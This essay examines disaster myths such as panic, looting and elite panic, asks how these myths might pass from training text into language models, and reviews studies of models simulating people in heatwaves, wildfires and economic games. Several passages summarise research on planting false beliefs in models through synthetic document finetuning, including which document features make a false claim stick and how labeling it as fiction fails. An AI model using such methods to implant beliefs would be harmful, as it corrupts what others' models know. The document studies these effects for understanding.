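Officials who believe survivors are helpless may think that people digging through rubble before the fire brigade arrives are in the way. According to Alkalai Tavori and colleagues, responders sometimes remove bystanders from the scene for fear that they will interfere, instead of giving them work to do. One study in their review, Lorenz, Schulze and Voss (2018), examines how people in Germany respond to disasters and treats the myths as an obstacle to working with citizens. The review cites it for the observation that authorities often view citizens' efforts as chaotic and are then surprised by how calm and orderly people are.

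Ignoring volunteers also causes problems for hospitals. Survivors often take casualties to the nearest hospital themselves, as they did after the Flint and Beecher tornado. If planners assume that ambulances will bring all the patients and spread them evenly among several hospitals, the nearest one can be overwhelmed and the roads around it blocked.

Some officials have practical reasons to be wary of volunteers. Several volunteer teams may search the same pile of rubble while nobody searches the next one. The review suggests appointing leaders, dividing volunteers into groups and keeping them in contact with a central hub. This takes staff time, which is scarce in the first hours, but so does sending volunteers home, which also leaves fewer people to search.

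### Survivors treated as suspects

After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, Mayor Eugene Schmitz gave permission to kill looters. Under such an order, a soldier who sees a man carrying goods out of a damaged shop may have to decide quickly whether the man is a thief or the owner. Soldiers also joined in looting Chinatown while its residents were away.

Modern measures are usually milder. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues describe checkpoints, extra identity checks and delays in letting people return home, and cite the earthquakes in L'Aquila, Italy, and Christchurch, New Zealand, as cases in which officials put control ahead of recovery. These measures are weak evidence that officials distrusted residents, because even officials who trusted them completely would have good reason to keep them away from damaged buildings that an aftershock could bring down. A rule that kept owners out of buildings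 engineers had found safe would be better evidence of distrust.

### Elite panic

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess proposed that researchers who study panic should look at people in power as well as the public. They argued that elites may fear that the public will panic, cause the public to panic, or panic themselves. Their examples include their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, when someone sent letters containing anthrax spores through the US mail. They called their argument "evocative, not definitive".

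Writers now commonly use "elite panic" for the fear of public disorder that leads officials to withhold information or put control before rescue. The label can mislead, because these officials may be calm and may have reasoned carefully from a false premise. It can also lead people to blame every failure on fear. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communication in the Fukushima Crisis* suggests that elite panic likely contributed to the delay in releasing the SPEEDI forecasts, but failed equipment and misunderstood maps account for much of the delay.

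Officials may also have an institutional interest in acting as though the public will panic. In *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, Tierney (2003) argued that the myths' return after the attacks of September 11, 2001, was no accident, because belief in a fragile public suited organizations that wanted more influence over how the country managed crises. Better training might change what officials do if they sincerely fear panic, but it probably won't be enough on its own if their organizations gain money and authority from the belief. Both motives can be present in one agency, and a public statement about preventing panic is consistent with either.

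### How secrecy can produce what officials fear

Withholding information can make people behave in the way officials expected. This can happen in four steps:

1. Officials expect panic, so they say little or play down the danger.
2. People notice that the official account does not match what they see or hear elsewhere.
3. They trust later announcements less and rely more on rumor.
4. When officials finally give an urgent instruction, some people ignore it and others leave in confusion, and the officials conclude that they were right about the public.

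There is evidence for parts of this loop, but most of it comes from other settings. Drury and colleagues cite research on protest policing, which found that officers who regard a crowd as a mob use force on peaceful people. The crowd sees this as unjust and becomes angry, which seems to confirm what the police believed. But protesters already have a reason to distrust the police, which people in a burning hotel may not have. The Woods Hole article quotes a recollection of officials insisting during the Fukushima disaster that there was no risk, while radiation rose far above safety limits. This illustrates the second step but does not show that people later ignored good advice.

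Secrecy can also cause harm by delaying escape, even if everyone trusts the authorities completely. Drury and colleagues note that some building managers and event stewards use a code phrase such as "Inspector Sands" to alert staff to a fire without telling the public. Suppose 300 people are in a hall whose doors let out 60 people a minute, and smoke will block the doors in eight minutes. With an immediate warning, everyone is out after five minutes. If the manager withholds the warning for five minutes to avoid a panic, only 180 people get out in time. The other 120 see that the exit is about to be blocked, and Quarantelli thought flight was most likely in these conditions.

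The anthrax attacks provide some evidence that trust helps. In *Facilitation of Risk Communication During the Anthrax Attacks of 2001*, Chess and Clarke (2007) found that professionals who already trusted one another shared information better across agencies and so communicated better with the public. Conflict among agencies had the opposite effect. Chess and Clarke also warned that centralized control, the usual remedy for confused messages, can suppress the improvisation that a crisis requires. Their finding about trust concerns professionals, so it supports the loop only indirectly.

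### When is control justified?

Some control measures are sensible even if the myths are false. Traffic police can keep a road open for ambulances, and a guard at a pharmacy may protect medicine survivors will need. Williams and colleagues describe the myths as statistical generalizations rather than absolute errors, so an official who expects looting in a particular place may be right. The curfew in the US Virgin Islands after the 2017 hurricanes may have been justified for this reason.

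Warnings also involve a tradeoff, since a false alarm or a rushed evacuation can kill people, especially hospital patients. Suppose officials expect 20 deaths if they withhold a warning. If they issue it, they expect 50 deaths if people panic and none if they don't. They should issue the warning if they put the chance of panic below 40 percent. An official who puts it at 5 percent expects 2.5 deaths from the warning and will issue it. An official who thinks panic is nearly certain will withhold it and expect to save about 30 lives. In this example the false belief alone changes the decision. If only one person would die without the warning, however, both officials would withhold it, and we could not infer their beliefs from the decision.

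Researchers seldom measure how these decisions affect deaths. Investigators can usually establish when officials issued a warning, but they can't observe what would have happened if it had come earlier. Commanders also tend to impose the strictest controls where damage and disorder are worst, so a simple comparison might find more deaths under strict control even if the controls saved lives. Comparing similar districts that received different orders for unrelated reasons, such as which side of a county line they were on, would give a fairer estimate.

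The same uncertainty applies to the proposed alternatives. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues recommend decentralized coordination, open communication and working with volunteers, which all fit well with research on how people behave. But they found no empirical study of whether adopting these recommendations changes what responders believe or decide in a disaster.

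## How could disaster myths pass from text into a language model?

A language model learns about disasters only from text, and people write about what seems worth mentioning. It can't compare a newspaper's account of looting with what happened on the streets, as an official who has worked through several hurricanes can. There seems to be no study that traces a disaster myth from training text into a model. The argument that this could happen rests on arithmetic, research into how models learn about other subjects, and some conjecture.

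### Reporting bias

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses breathing and dying to illustrate this gap between events and text, which it calls "reporting bias", a term from a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. People breathe all the time, but writers are more likely to mention a person dying, because nobody needs to be told that someone is breathing. Writers also rarely mention that no one looted a street after a storm.

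An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose looting follows 20 of 1,000 disasters. Each of those 20 attracts 1,000 news stories, half of which mention the looting. Each of the other 980 attracts 100 stories, of which 5 percent repeat a false rumor of looting and 1 percent report that there was none.

| | Disasters with looting | Disasters without looting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
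| Disasters | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Stories | 20,000 | 98,000 | 118,000 |
| Stories that report looting | 10,000 | 4,900 | 14,900 |
| Stories that report no looting | 0 | 980 | 980 |

About 13 percent of the stories report looting, although it followed only 2 percent of the disasters. Most stories do not mention looting. Of those that do, about 94 percent report that it happened.

What a model would learn from these stories depends on how it treats the ones that don't mention looting. Pretraining would reward it for mentioning looting in about 13 percent of the typical disaster news stories it writes. If a user asks whether looting followed a particular storm, the model may rely only on stories that discuss looting, and could then estimate a probability closer to 94 percent. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often looting actually follows disasters.

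Better fact-checking would barely help. Without the 4,900 false rumors, 91 percent of the stories that address whether looting occurred would still report it. More denials would help, but not enough. If every story about the 980 quiet disasters that now doesn't mention looting reported that there was none, about 14 percent of the stories that address looting would still report it, because the 20 bad disasters attract so much coverage.

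The stories contain enough information to work out the right answer. Someone who sorted them by disaster would find that half the stories about some disasters mention looting, compared with 5 percent of the stories about the rest, and could conclude that about 20 disasters had a serious looting problem. A model that learns facts about individual disasters might be able to do something similar. But pretraining rewards it for predicting the stories, which does not require counting disasters.

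Collecting more text of the same kind would not change these percentages. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that learn from captioned images, because people leave the same things out however many captions they write. In one large collection, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent of the captions, but only 0.2 percent of the data helps a model learn to reason about time. Models can fill some gaps by combining things they have learned separately. "Green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", yet these models handle yellow bananas well because they have learned about yellow things and about bananas. A model might likewise work out that looting is uncommon from what it has read about neighbors, police and empty shops.

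The people who write the text may also overestimate how common vivid events are. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, suggest that models may pick up the mental shortcuts behind such errors from human writing. Their tests don't show whether this happens with disasters, because they measured things like whether a model's choice changes with the order of the options, not how common the model thinks an event is.

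### Occupations in books

The best-measured parallel concerns the jobs that models give to invented people. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), Bian, Han and colleagues had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families invent participants for group chats. They sorted the participants' occupations into standard categories and compared them with estimates of the world's workforce in 2023. They also counted how often occupations in each category appear in Google's collection of digitized books, as a rough stand-in for training text.

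| Occupations | Share of the world's workers | Share of occupation mentions in books | Share of the people models invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6–62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% | up to 13.5% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7–6.4% |

Every model generated professionals at more than twice their real share and farm and elementary workers at less than a sixth of theirs. The books were skewed in the same direction. Bian and colleagues conclude that models inherit reporting bias from their training text. If so, training text that covers teachers far more than farm laborers could also cover looters far more than people who stayed home and swept up glass.

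The study did not test whether changing the training text would change the people the models invented, and the researchers describe their evidence on causes as correlational. Inventing someone for a chat is also a different task from estimating the makeup of the workforce. A model may invent a software engineer because software engineers often chat online, even if it would correctly answer that farm workers are more numerous. The comparison would have been more informative if the researchers had also asked the models what share of the world's workers are professionals.

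### Press freedom

In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) compared six models' judgments with expert ratings. They asked each model 117 multiple-choice questions about each of 180 countries, taken from the survey behind Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. All six models tended to be more pessimistic than the experts. DeepSeek underestimated press freedom in 71 percent of countries and ChatGPT in 97 percent, and the average shortfall ranged from about 6 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

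The models underestimated press freedom the most in free countries. Loaiza and colleagues think this is because journalists there can publish a lot of criticism, including reports of attacks on press freedom, while authoritarian governments suppress it. Training text from both kinds of country would therefore contain more complaints about press freedom in Norway than conditions there justify. Similarly, a country with independent newspapers and reliable police records could produce more text about looting after a disaster than a country without them, even if looters robbed the same number of shops in both.

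This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by counting critical articles about each country, and it does not fit all of their results. ChatGPT rated all but about five countries too low, so it must have been too harsh on most authoritarian ones, whereas censorship that hid the worst abuses should have made the models' ratings of those countries too favorable. American models were also less harsh on the United States than their other ratings would predict, although American journalists publish plenty of criticism of their own country.

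The shortfalls could also be largest in the freest countries for a statistical reason. An uncertain model that gives every country a similar, fairly low score will underestimate the freest countries most, whatever text it was trained on. The evidence for overall pessimism is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause. Still, the result shows that models can be systematically more pessimistic than experts about a social question, even after post-training.

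Models from different companies may share such errors because they learn from similar text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) identifies 172 items about the world's writing systems on which four models all gave the same wrong answer, and attributes the errors to sources the models share. If several chatbots agree that looting usually follows earthquakes, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

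### Do models keep fiction apart from fact?

Developers train language models on a lot of fiction. Roland and So (2026) report in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. To find out what novels contribute, they trained two versions of BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018. One learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

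They then hid words in passages that neither version had seen and asked each version to fill them in. On novels, the version trained on fiction was right 66 percent of the time and the other version 54 percent. On Wikipedia, the fiction version scored 63 percent and the other 65 percent, a small gap that may only reflect its having been trained on less Wikipedia text. Training on novels therefore made the model much better at predicting fiction without making it much worse at predicting encyclopedia articles.

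Roland and So also looked for the passages in novels where training on fiction helped the model most. Every passage in their sample had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax, often with conflict between the characters. They counted sex scenes and the discovery of clues as climaxes, so this is not evidence about disasters in particular. But it suggests that fiction is an important source of what a model learns about how people treat each other when the stakes are high, and novelists have reasons to show people acting violently or selfishly in those moments.

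Models can usually distinguish real things from fictional ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked a small model whether various things were real or fictional, and measured how much more probability it assigned to "real" for 24 real things than for fictional ones. Some of the fictional things were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, so the model had never read about them. The original model did this well, but finetuning it on documents that presented one false claim as true made it worse at recognizing the invented things as fictional.

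However, knowing that Hogwarts is fictional is easier than knowing which parts of a disaster film are. A novelist makes up the names and the plot but usually wants the characters to behave as real people would. Roland and So discuss the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher's argument that characters in novels refer to types of people who exist, even though the characters themselves don't. A reader can therefore learn something true about grief from a novel. Similarly, a model could correctly classify *Independence Day* as a film and still pick up the myth that frightened crowds trample people, since few scripts come with a note explaining which parts are invented.

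A model that can identify fiction may also fail to do so when answering questions about it. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues had 13 models make up concepts in subjects such as physics and write multiple-choice questions about them. When asked directly whether a passage described a real concept, models often answered correctly that it did not. They identified the concept as made up much less often when answering a question about it, even when "the concept does not exist" was an option. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

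More recent experiments show that labeling a claim as fictional may not stop a model from learning it as fact. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on documents containing made-up claims, such as one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Even when the documents labeled the claims as fictional, one model's rate of belief in them rose from 12 percent to more than 97 percent.

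Readers of the study pointed out that if pretraining worked the same way, models would believe Harry Potter was real. They don't, perhaps because so many other documents make it clear that he is a character in books and films. One of the researchers also described finetuning a model on documents in which an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake but dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the 2015 disaster film *San Andreas*. The researcher suspected that the training had been too weak, but the model also had other evidence that San Francisco was standing in 2024. It would have less evidence of this kind about whether crowds usually panic, because people rarely write about crowds that stay calm.

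### What makes a claim stick

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how text changes a model's beliefs. The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed them with ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up cakes all the time.

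The main experiments tested 24 false claims. The finetuned model often applied a claim in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually defended the claim in a debate, and kept it even after being told that it had just been trained on something false. Plausible claims held up better than those that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity. Most people find it plausible that crowds panic, so that belief is probably closer to the claims that held up well.

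To find out which features of the documents mattered, Slocum and colleagues began with poor ones that contradicted each other, stated the claim vaguely and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had another model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with one another or state the claim more directly greatly strengthened the belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

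The model learned a claim about equally well whether the documents attributed it to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the change in vocabulary may not have been the cause.

If pretraining works similarly, a peer-reviewed study of evacuations would not influence a model much more than a thriller would. Consistency and directness could favor either the research or the myth. Sociologists often state directly that panic is rare, but they disagree about what the word means and add exceptions. News stories and films seldom state that people panic in disasters, but many presuppose it, for example by reporting that troops have arrived to prevent looting.

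The variety of documents that make a claim may matter more than their number. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety had little effect on whether the model affirmed the claim when asked directly, but made it much more likely to apply the claim in other tasks. Disaster myths appear in films, news, speeches, everyday conversation and some official guidance, while the research appears mostly in academic papers and articles explaining those papers. A model could therefore state the research findings when asked directly but still rely on the myths in other tasks. This is an inference from one experiment on quite different claims.

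The volume of text would not be an obstacle. The false claims usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and the world's newspapers have surely printed more stories than that about looting. But the finetuned models were trained on thousands of documents supporting a claim and almost none against it, whereas pretraining text would include both. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that which claim a model adopts depends on how often each one appears or how trustworthy its sources look. If trustworthiness matters, disaster research would have more influence than their own experiment implies.

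*FictionalQA* (2025) found that training a model on the shortest, plainest statement of a fact might not be the fastest way to teach it, so a direct statement may work better inside a fuller document than on its own. *From Style to Facts*, a study of finetuned versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that numbers can be harder for models to retain than categorical facts. A model might therefore retain the claim that looting is rare, or that it is common, but not the measured rates.

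### Text that contradicts the myths

Training data also includes sociological research on disasters, along with encyclopedia entries, magazine articles and blog posts that retell it. There is much less of this text than disaster news and fiction, but it may strongly influence some answers. People who believe that crowds panic rarely write essays defending the idea, because it seems obvious to them. Most people who discuss whether crowds panic are researchers or journalists who have learned that crowds usually don't. Reporting bias can therefore favor the research when a user asks directly whether crowds panic, and the myth when a user asks for a story, a plan or a forecast.

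How a writer debunks a myth may also matter. In the main experiment by Mayne and colleagues, documents described each false claim as true, but began and ended with several sentences warning that it was made up. Average belief in the claims still rose from 2.5 to 88.6 percent, almost as high as the 92.4 percent for documents with no warning. Explaining what had really happened, such as who had won a race, reduced belief to 39.9 percent. When the denial was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0 percent for one claim and 7 percent for another.

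Many popular articles about disaster myths use the riskier format, with "Myth: people panic" as a heading, followed by a description of the myth and then the research findings. If pretraining resembles these experiments, the wording "Most people do not panic" would be safer. But when the models in the study read the same documents in a prompt instead of training on them, they mostly rejected the false claims, so a chatbot that looks up such an article should usually interpret it correctly.

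Pretraining may also be less likely to instill a false belief because it mixes many kinds of documents. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished test in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it directly. For the most implausible claims, the model's belief ended up near zero. That result may not hold for a plausible claim, such as that looters follow hurricanes.

### The opposing pull of post-training

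Post-training could push a model toward expecting the best of people. Bian and colleagues examined PRISM and UltraFeedback, two collections of answers, rated by people or models, that developers use to teach models what users like. In both, the preferred answers were more positive in tone than the others, so training on these ratings would reward a model for sounding positive. The difference in tone was larger in PRISM.

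The models' group chats in the same study were also more positive and repetitive than conversations between people, and contained less disagreement. In a test with one small model, groups of more than five became more positive as they grew. Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the others, and o3 did not differ significantly from people in one comparison. The human conversations came from pairs of paid workers making small talk or discussing assigned reading, so the comparison doesn't test how realistic the models would be in an emergency.

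Bian and colleagues warn that a model with this bias might predict that everyone stays calm in a health crisis and so fail to predict panic buying. The risk is real, but shelves can empty without panic, as in the toilet paper example, and a model with an accurate view of people could predict the empty shelves.

Text can also have a positive tone and still assume that people will behave badly. A chatbot might write, "Police are working hard to keep looters away, and your community will come through this stronger." Sentiment analysis software could score this as positive, even though the sentence assumes that looters are coming. In the press freedom study, all six models had been through post-training and still judged most countries too harshly. Post-training may therefore change how a model talks about people more than what it expects them to do.

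Post-training may even preserve some of the biases of pretraining. Developers often start from a pretrained language model when they build the reward model that scores answers during post-training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models and found that most of them gave common words higher scores than rare ones, even when the question asked for the worst thing ever. This suggests that word frequencies in the pretraining text may affect the scores. The finding is far from showing that a reward model prefers answers about looting, because the test scored single words, and for positive questions the effect weakened once the researchers accounted for how positive the words were.

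### Rival predictions

These forces lead to different predictions about how a model will behave, and some of them could operate in the same model.

| If this force dominates | A model should | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | Overestimate looting and panic, especially the kinds that make news, and underestimate harms that get little coverage | Forecasts that match field data for heavily and lightly reported behavior alike |
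| Fiction | Expect selfish crowds even in realistic forecasts and simulations | Stampedes in film scripts but not in forecasts |
| Research and its retellings | Answer direct questions about the myths correctly | Frequent agreement with plainly worded myths |
| Positive post-training | Portray people as more cooperative than they are, and miss real looting or domestic violence | No difference between a model's expectations before and after post-training |

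A model will most likely answer questions about the myths correctly but still rely on them when nobody mentions panic or looting. The experiments on variety in training documents and on invented concepts both suggest this, though neither concerned disasters. If post-training also affects what models expect, a model might simulate residents who are too kind while still forecasting too much crime, because it speaks as a person in a simulation but only gives a number in a forecast.

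Opposing errors could also cancel out. Suppose burglars break into 4 percent of damaged homes, reporting bias raises a model's estimate to 8 percent, and post-training halves it. The model would be right about burglary but would underestimate behavior that newspapers rarely cover, because post-training would also halve estimates that reporting bias had not inflated.

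## What do models say and predict about people in disasters?

Nobody seems to have published a study that gives language models a disaster-myth questionnaire like those given to British police officers and Israeli first responders. We therefore don't know how often models agree that crowds panic or that looting is common. Benchmarks of disaster knowledge, such as DisasterQA and RESPONSE, don't measure this, because a model can give the correct emergency procedure and still be wrong about how the public will react.

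The best evidence comes from studies that use models to imitate or predict people and then compare the results with data on real people. One of these studies covers a heatwave and another covers three wildfires. Two more use economic games, in which players can cooperate or profit at one another's expense. Several other projects build panic into a simulation or a prediction from the start, so they mostly show what their designers mean by "panic".

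### A heatwave in Philadelphia

In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) simulated how people in Philadelphia spent their time during a heatwave in July 2024. They compared the activities of 369 simulated agents with the survey answers 603 residents gave during the heatwave. Heatwaves rarely make people flee, so the study tests small adjustments to daily life, and its results don't apply to stampedes or looting.

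The researchers compared two versions of the simulation. In the ungrounded version, agents ran on an existing platform, AgentSociety, and acted on needs such as hunger, energy, safety and company. The grounded version added measured data on how people behave. Each grounded agent had a realistic age, job and household, and a typical daily routine taken from the American Time Use Survey. The researchers told each of these agents to follow its routine unless circumstances gave it a reason to change. Neither version had access to the heatwave survey.

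Grounding made the agents much more realistic. The correlation between simulated and reported activities during the heatwave was 0.84 for grounded agents and 0.35 for ungrounded ones, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. But both versions reacted too little to the heat. The grounded agents changed their behavior 46.4 percent as much as real residents did, and the ungrounded agents changed theirs 20.6 percent as much.

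These two percentages measure only the size of the change, so an agent that changed the wrong habits would still get credit. The table shows how the share of time spent on each activity changed during the heatwave, in percentage points.

| Activity | Real residents | Grounded agents | Ungrounded agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating, sleeping and other biological needs | −10.4 | −6.7 | +3.8 |
| Leisure | +4.6 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
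| Health | +4.5 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Household tasks | +4.2 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Work or study | +2.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| Errands and other obligations | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Travel and other | −1.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 |

The ungrounded agents ate and slept more and worked less, while real residents did the reverse. The heat probably had little to do with this apparent example of the myth of helplessness, because on ordinary days the ungrounded agents also spent much of their time on biological needs and hardly worked. A platform that makes agents act on hunger and tiredness could produce that result regardless of the language model's beliefs about people. Xia and colleagues do not name the model, which makes it even harder to draw conclusions about models in general.

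The figures for real residents are also doubtful. A fall of 10.4 percentage points over a whole day would mean about two and a half hours less eating and sleeping, which is hard to attribute to hot weather. The normal-day figures apparently come from the time-use survey and the heatwave figures from a separate online questionnaire, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the two surveys' questions about activities. If so, the real change was smaller, and the agents underreacted less than the percentages suggest.

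A useful comparison would have been a simple forecast that everyone would keep to their normal routine. The grounded agents already had information about those routines, and during a heatwave most people still spend most of the day sleeping, working and relaxing at their usual hours. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the close match came from the language model.

### Who leaves when a wildfire approaches?

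Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, tested whether models could tell which residents had evacuated from a wildfire. They used surveys of people who had been through the 2018 Carr Fire and the 2019 Kincade Fire in California, and the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado. Among respondents, 89 percent evacuated from the Carr Fire, 81 percent from the Kincade Fire and 54 percent from the Marshall Fire. The model received a resident's answers on topics such as warnings, household members and medical conditions, and had to decide whether that person had evacuated.

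On the combined data, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 73.8 percent of the time when asked directly. It correctly identified 82 percent of the people who left but only 31 percent of those who stayed. These figures imply that about 84 percent of the people in this test left, so guessing that everyone left would have been more accurate than the model.

GPT-4o wrongly predicted that most of the people who stayed would leave, but it also predicted that many people who left would stay. These errors roughly canceled out, so overall it did not predict much more flight than occurred. The next table shows the overall shares, calculated from the accuracy figures that Chen and colleagues report.

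| Test | Actually stayed | GPT-4o predicted would stay |
|---|---|---|
| All three fires combined | 16% | 20% |
| Kincade Fire only | 20% | 23% |
| Marshall Fire only | 46% | 56% |
| Trained on Marshall, tested on Kincade | 19% | 16% |
| Trained on Kincade, tested on Marshall | 55% | 21% |

In three of the five tests, GPT-4o slightly overestimated how many people would stay. Its one large error came when the researchers used the Kincade Fire for training and the Marshall Fire for testing. It predicted that nearly four in five people would leave, but fewer than half did. GPT-4o most likely generalized from a fire in which most people evacuated to one in which many did not. A random forest, an ordinary statistical method, did worse in the same test and predicted that everyone would leave. The error is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o picked up a belief about disasters from news or films.

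Chen and colleagues also built a system called FLARE, which makes the model reason in stages:

1. A statistical step picks out the survey answers that best predict how much danger people felt they were in.
2. The model describes how the resident probably judged the threat of injury or death, and then the risk to homes and the neighborhood.
3. It predicts whether the resident left, after looking at similar cases that it had earlier got wrong.

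With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as the model, FLARE was right 89.5 percent of the time and identified 75 percent of the people who stayed. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the test groups seem to have differed. Judging by the published figures, 16 percent of the people in the test of GPT-4o alone had stayed, compared with about 29 percent in the test of FLARE with GPT-4o.

Claude 3.5 made a more consistent error in the second stage, when it had to estimate how each resident had rated the danger on a scale from 1 to 5. It tended to choose moderate scores. It gave a 3 to 80 percent of the residents who had rated the risk to their homes or neighborhood at 5, and often gave a 2 to those who had rated the threat of injury or death at 1. Its estimates therefore made residents seem more alike than they were. Chen and colleagues point out that the most frightened and least worried residents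 are the ones whose feelings are most likely to decide whether they leave.

A 2024 study found that language models assume people are more rational than they are. A model with this bias might predict that every household will leave soon after a clear warning, and miss the delay that is common in real fires. The wildfire tests can't show whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 makes that mistake, because they recorded whether people left, not how long they took. Both models are also old by now.

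### Cooperation in economic games

Some problems in a disaster, such as the rush to buy toilet paper before a storm, resemble the games economists use to study cooperation. If models overestimate how selfish people are, the players they simulate should exploit one another more than real players do.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 small models from families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and found that they usually exploit one another less than people do. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose ten times whether to cooperate. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. In published experiments, people cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time. None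 of the models fell within that range. Ten cooperated between 73 and 100 percent of the time, and the other two hardly ever did.

In a second game, each of four players receives 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool returns 0.4 points to each player, so the group gets back 1.6 points but the contributor loses 0.6. Real players typically contribute about half their points at first, then give less each round as they see others holding back. By the tenth round they contribute about 15 percent.

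Eight of the 11 models with enough data began close to the human level of contribution, but none ended close to it. People contributed less as the rounds went on, whereas seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, three did not change, and only one declined. If the same error affected a simulated disaster, the simulated residents would keep sharing supplies long after real people had stopped.

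The models' behavior was also more uniform than that of a real population, which includes people who cooperate, people who exploit them, and people who change their minds. Six of the 12 models cooperated at almost exactly the same rate in every run of the prisoner's dilemma. Five of those six always cooperated, and the sixth never did.

However, the same models could be harsh when the rules let them hurt each other. In another version of the common-pool game, players could spend 1 point to take 3 points from someone else. This option makes groups of people contribute more, because those who hold back expect to lose points. Bin Tareaf could compare nine models with and without the punishment option. Adding it reduced final contributions in four of them, in one case by 53 percent of a player's points. Cooperation fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment.

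Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two choices, one Qwen model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Gemma 2 never cooperated when told to act as a self-interested person. A tendency that depends on which option comes first is too unstable to count as a belief about people. These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so their results may not carry over to the most capable models.

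*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, could predict people's behavior after the rules of a game changed. Disasters also put people in situations that earlier data may not cover. The study used three kinds of game: a common-pool game, three-way bargaining over chips, and a game in which players request money and can earn a bonus that depends on the other player's request.

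They scored how closely the simulated results matched those of real players. A score of 0 means the simulation did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means it matched the real players about as well as a second group of real people would. The table compares three ways of describing the players to the model.

| Game | No description | Best general-purpose persona | One trait from earlier players |
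|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 |
| Money request | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 |

Without a description of the player, GPT-5-mini predicted play in the common-pool game no better than an uninformed guess. Generic personas, with details such as age, occupation or survey opinions, helped only a little. Giving the model one relevant tendency, taken from records of how earlier players behaved, helped far more. In the common-pool game, the most useful tendency was how sharply a person cut contributions after others behaved badly.

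This fits Bin Tareaf's finding that simulated players don't withdraw their cooperation the way real players do. But the scores measure only how far the simulations were from the human results, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5-mini's players were too generous. A later model, GPT-5.1, did not solve the problem either. Without a description, it scored 91.6 in bargaining but −9.3 in the common-pool game.

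Data about people can also make predictions worse if it comes from the wrong situation. When Na and colleagues used a trait from the money-request game to simulate the common-pool game, the score fell to −68.0. Data on how people behave in hurricanes might likewise mislead a model about how they behave in a chemical leak.

A good overall score can hide mistakes about how people respond to particular conditions. In the money-request game, adding the trait description brought the simulation closer to people's behavior when the researchers pooled results across many versions of the rules. When they looked at each version separately, the simulation without any description was closer. Similarly, an evacuation model could predict the right total number of evacuees across ten storms but get the numbers for individual storms wrong.

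### Simulated people who panic

Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations*, simulated a fire in an office building with 600 agents, all run by the OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b. Each agent received up to five warnings, which progressed from a slight possibility of fire on another floor to thick smoke spreading rapidly. After each warning, the agent had to choose between "Evacuate", "Continue" and "Panic". An agent that chose "Panic" stopped where it was and waited for rescue.

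In this simulation, "panic" means freezing. Agents could not push past colleagues or trample anyone, so the simulation could not show mass panic. Some people do freeze in real emergencies, but a reader who saw only the word "panic" in the results could easily imagine a stampede.

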